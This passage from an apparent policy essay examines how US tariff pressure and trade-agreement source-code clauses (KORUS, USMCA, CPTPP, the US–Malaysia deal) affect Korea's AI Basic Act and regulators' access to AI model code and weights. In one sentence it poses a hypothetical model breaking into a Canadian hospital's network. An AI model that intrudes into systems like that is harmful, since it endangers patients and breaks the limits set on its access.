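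The report also criticised security rules for cloud services. To sell to Korean public bodies, a provider needs a certificate, and getting one can require keeping data and staff in Korea. American companies worry that a newer framework will also require physically separate networks. According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier*, USTR also repeated older complaints about bills to regulate online platforms, fees that content companies might have to pay internet providers, and limits on exporting map data.

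Neither article suggests that USTR regarded Korea's safety duties as a serious barrier, though the report may contain a line on the AI Basic Act that both left out. The Commerce Department's guide also expresses little concern about the duties. It calls the Act "flexible" compared with European law and tells American exporters that Korea "remains attractive".

USTR's complaint about encryption is more worrying for a country that hopes to protect itself by following international standards. Korean public bodies must buy network equipment that uses encryption methods developed in Korea, ARIA or SEED, instead of AES, which most of the world uses. USTR acknowledged that the Korean methods comply with ISO standards, but it complained because only Korea uses them and American companies have to build separate products. A government that follows an international standard can get a presumption in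 its favour at the WTO, but the other side in a bilateral negotiation can ignore the standard.

### How tariff pressure works

In November 2025 the United States and Korea announced a trade deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, it lowered the American tariff on most Korean goods from 25% to 15%, and the tariff on cars to 15%. Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. USTR's *Korea Strategic Trade and Investment Deal* also includes a commitment that American companies will not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, "including network usage fees and online platform regulations". Under the deal, the two countries will also make it easier to move data across borders.

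The fact sheet doesn't mention AI safety, but the word "including" means that its two examples aren't a complete list. An American negotiator could therefore argue that a rule on AI models is also an unnecessary barrier. WTO judges have spent decades working out when a rule is necessary and who has to prove it, while the fact sheet offers no test. According to USTR's *Joint Fact Sheet*, a committee of officials under KORUS was to adopt more detailed commitments. In September, the Congressional Research Service still couldn't say whether the deal changed KORUS or was a separate agreement.

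The United States has several ways to raise tariffs if it objects to another country's conduct. President Trump set the country-specific tariffs under emergency powers. After the Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2026, he lifted them and imposed a 10% tariff on imports from all countries under another law, which allowed it only until July. On 23 July the administration put a 12.5% tariff on most Korean goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974.

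Under Section 301, USTR can investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs if it decides for itself that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable even if it breaks no treaty. USTR imposed the July tariff because Korea had not banned imports made with forced labour. It had opened that investigation by the end of March, about four months before the tariff. Peru waited eighteen months for a final WTO ruling on its sardines, and the WTO only told the EU to change its law.

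After the Supreme Court's decision, the US would probably need a little longer to carry out its threat, because the president can no longer impose this kind of tariff overnight under emergency powers. The decision didn't make the outcome much easier to predict. Korean officials thought they had agreed on 15%, then had to ask Washington to confirm that new Section 301 tariffs wouldn't take the total above that. A second investigation, into excess industrial capacity, could still add to the 12.5%.

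A WTO complaint has to identify the rule at issue and explain which treaty article it breaks, but a government can link a tariff threat to almost any policy it objects to. The Asia Business Daily's *From Tariffs to Regulatory Overhaul* notes that demands for deregulation carry much more weight when they come with hints of higher tariffs. In 2025 the United States imported $42.5 billion of cars and parts from Korea. Returning the tariff on them from 15% to 25% would cost about $4.3 billion a year at the same volume. A Korean trade minister would not want to risk that to defend a rule with a maximum fine of $21,000.

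The United States has already come close to using Section 301 over Korean digital regulation. Coupang, an American company that runs Korea's largest online shop, reported a data breach in November 2025, and several Korean regulators opened investigations. In January USTR received a petition to investigate Korea's treatment of the company. A House committee concluded in July that Korean regulators discriminated against American businesses, which Korea denies. By mid-September USTR hadn't opened a case. The Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, says in The Asia Business Daily's *Seeking Results in the Digital Sector* that he would rather negotiate over digital rules but "we will use the tools if needed".

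Korea has legal arguments against such tariffs. In 2020 a WTO panel found that earlier Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, and the tariffs stayed in place.

### Has the pressure changed a safety duty?

No public evidence shows that American pressure has changed a Korean AI safety duty. Korea kept the compute threshold despite objections from CCIA and ITIF. The ministry had already put the two extra criteria in its draft guidelines when CCIA commented, so they weren't a concession.

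The grace period comes closest. CCIA asked for enforcement to be delayed by at least six months and preferably a year, ITIF also wanted a delay, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. But the ministry presents this as part of its general policy of "minimum regulation", and Korean companies benefit from it too. It postpones fines but doesn't change what Article 32 requires. American lobbying may have helped bring about the delay, but the Korean government had its own reasons for it.

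Korea's decision on map data is a better example of successful pressure. Google first asked for permission to export detailed maps of Korea in 2007. Korea refused for years, then conditionally approved the request on 3 March 2026, less than two weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling. The official reason was tourism, but The Asia Business Daily reports that analysts saw the approval as a bargaining chip in the tariff talks. When USTR published its report four weeks later, the Korean trade ministry promised to continue close consultations, according to *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (Lee, 2026).

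Korean politicians are still proposing stricter rules on AI. 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A power to designate models could cover an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. It would also make Korea an easier target for trade pressure, because a minister who designated three American models and no Korean ones would have to explain each choice to the US government.

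In November the government's AI strategy committee became more cautious about new legislation. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports the committee's position that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. Ministries may still legislate quickly if misuse of AI threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it. The committee was responding to a sharp rise in the number of bills. Members had proposed 477 that mentioned AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament. That rise is enough to explain the committee's caution without any American pressure. But officials who know that a new duty could come up in tariff talks may also quietly leave it out of a draft, and outsiders couldn't tell.

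### When a treaty protects source code

Some trade agreements limit safety testing more directly, by forbidding governments from demanding a program's source code. Companies asked for these clauses because they feared that a government would require them to hand over their code to enter the market, and then pass it to a local competitor.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has one of the broadest bans on requiring access to source code. A government may not require access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. An exception lets a regulator obtain the code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it protects the code from unauthorised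 disclosure.

If Canada's government asked an American developer for a copy of its model weights, the USMCA's source code clause probably wouldn't apply, because weights are learned numbers, not text that programmers write. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. A developer could argue that the weights determine such a sequence and are worth far more than the code. But the clause protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in the source code, and a file of weights contains no source code. Canada would have a weaker case if it also demanded the developer's training software.

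The exception would cover a request for code after an incident. If a model had broken into a Canadian hospital's network, for example, the regulator would be conducting a specific investigation into a specific product.

A routine evaluation of every large model is harder to justify as a "specific" examination. If Canada required all developers to submit their source code before release, without suspecting any of them, it could argue that each examination is specific because it examines each model separately. The developer would answer that the word "specific" then excludes nothing, and that the clause forbids exactly this kind of demand for code before sale. The developer seems to have the better argument. Canada could still rely on the agreement's general exceptions, or on its security exception, which lets a member take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security. Unlike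 GATT's security exception, this one doesn't require a war or an emergency.

Canada could avoid the dispute by not asking for source code. Testers can run and retrain a model inside the developer's facility, as in Norland's redesigned law, without reading the company's code. Source-code clauses are therefore a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to know how a developer built its model than for one that wants to know what the model can do.

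### Which clauses bind Korea?

The clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among twelve countries, is narrower in some ways. It protects source code but doesn't mention algorithms, and it covers only mass-market software, not software for critical infrastructure. But unlike the USMCA's clause, it has no exception for regulators' investigations. Korea has begun domestic procedures for a possible application to join the CPTPP.

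Recent American deals go further. The agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. It would be hard to argue that this wording excludes model weights. A country that signed such a clause might breach it by passing a safety law like the first version of Norland's, which required a copy of the weights before release.

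| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Does it bind Korea? |
|---|---|---|
| KORUS | No source-code clause | Yes |
| DEPA, a digital agreement with Singapore, Chile and New Zealand | Secrets of encryption products, but not source code in general | Yes, since 2024 |
| Korea–Singapore digital agreement | Source code | Yes, since 2023, but only towards Singapore |
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software | No |
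| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | No |
| US–Malaysia agreement | Technology, source code and other proprietary knowledge | No |

Korea therefore hasn't made the United States any promise about source code in KORUS, and the fact sheet on the November 2025 deal doesn't mention it either. That could change if KORUS adopts the USMCA's digital rules, which the Congressional Research Service notes some policy experts want. In March 2025, Korea and the EU also finished negotiating a digital trade agreement with a source-code clause, which binds Korea only once the agreement is in force.

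A group of WTO members tried to agree on a similar clause in their talks on electronic commerce, which began in 2019. The United States was one of its main supporters until October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its backing, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. The text that the organisers published in July 2024 contains no source-code clause. The Trump administration has since returned to the idea in bilateral deals, where a country facing a tariff has less power to refuse than a group of countries would at the WTO.
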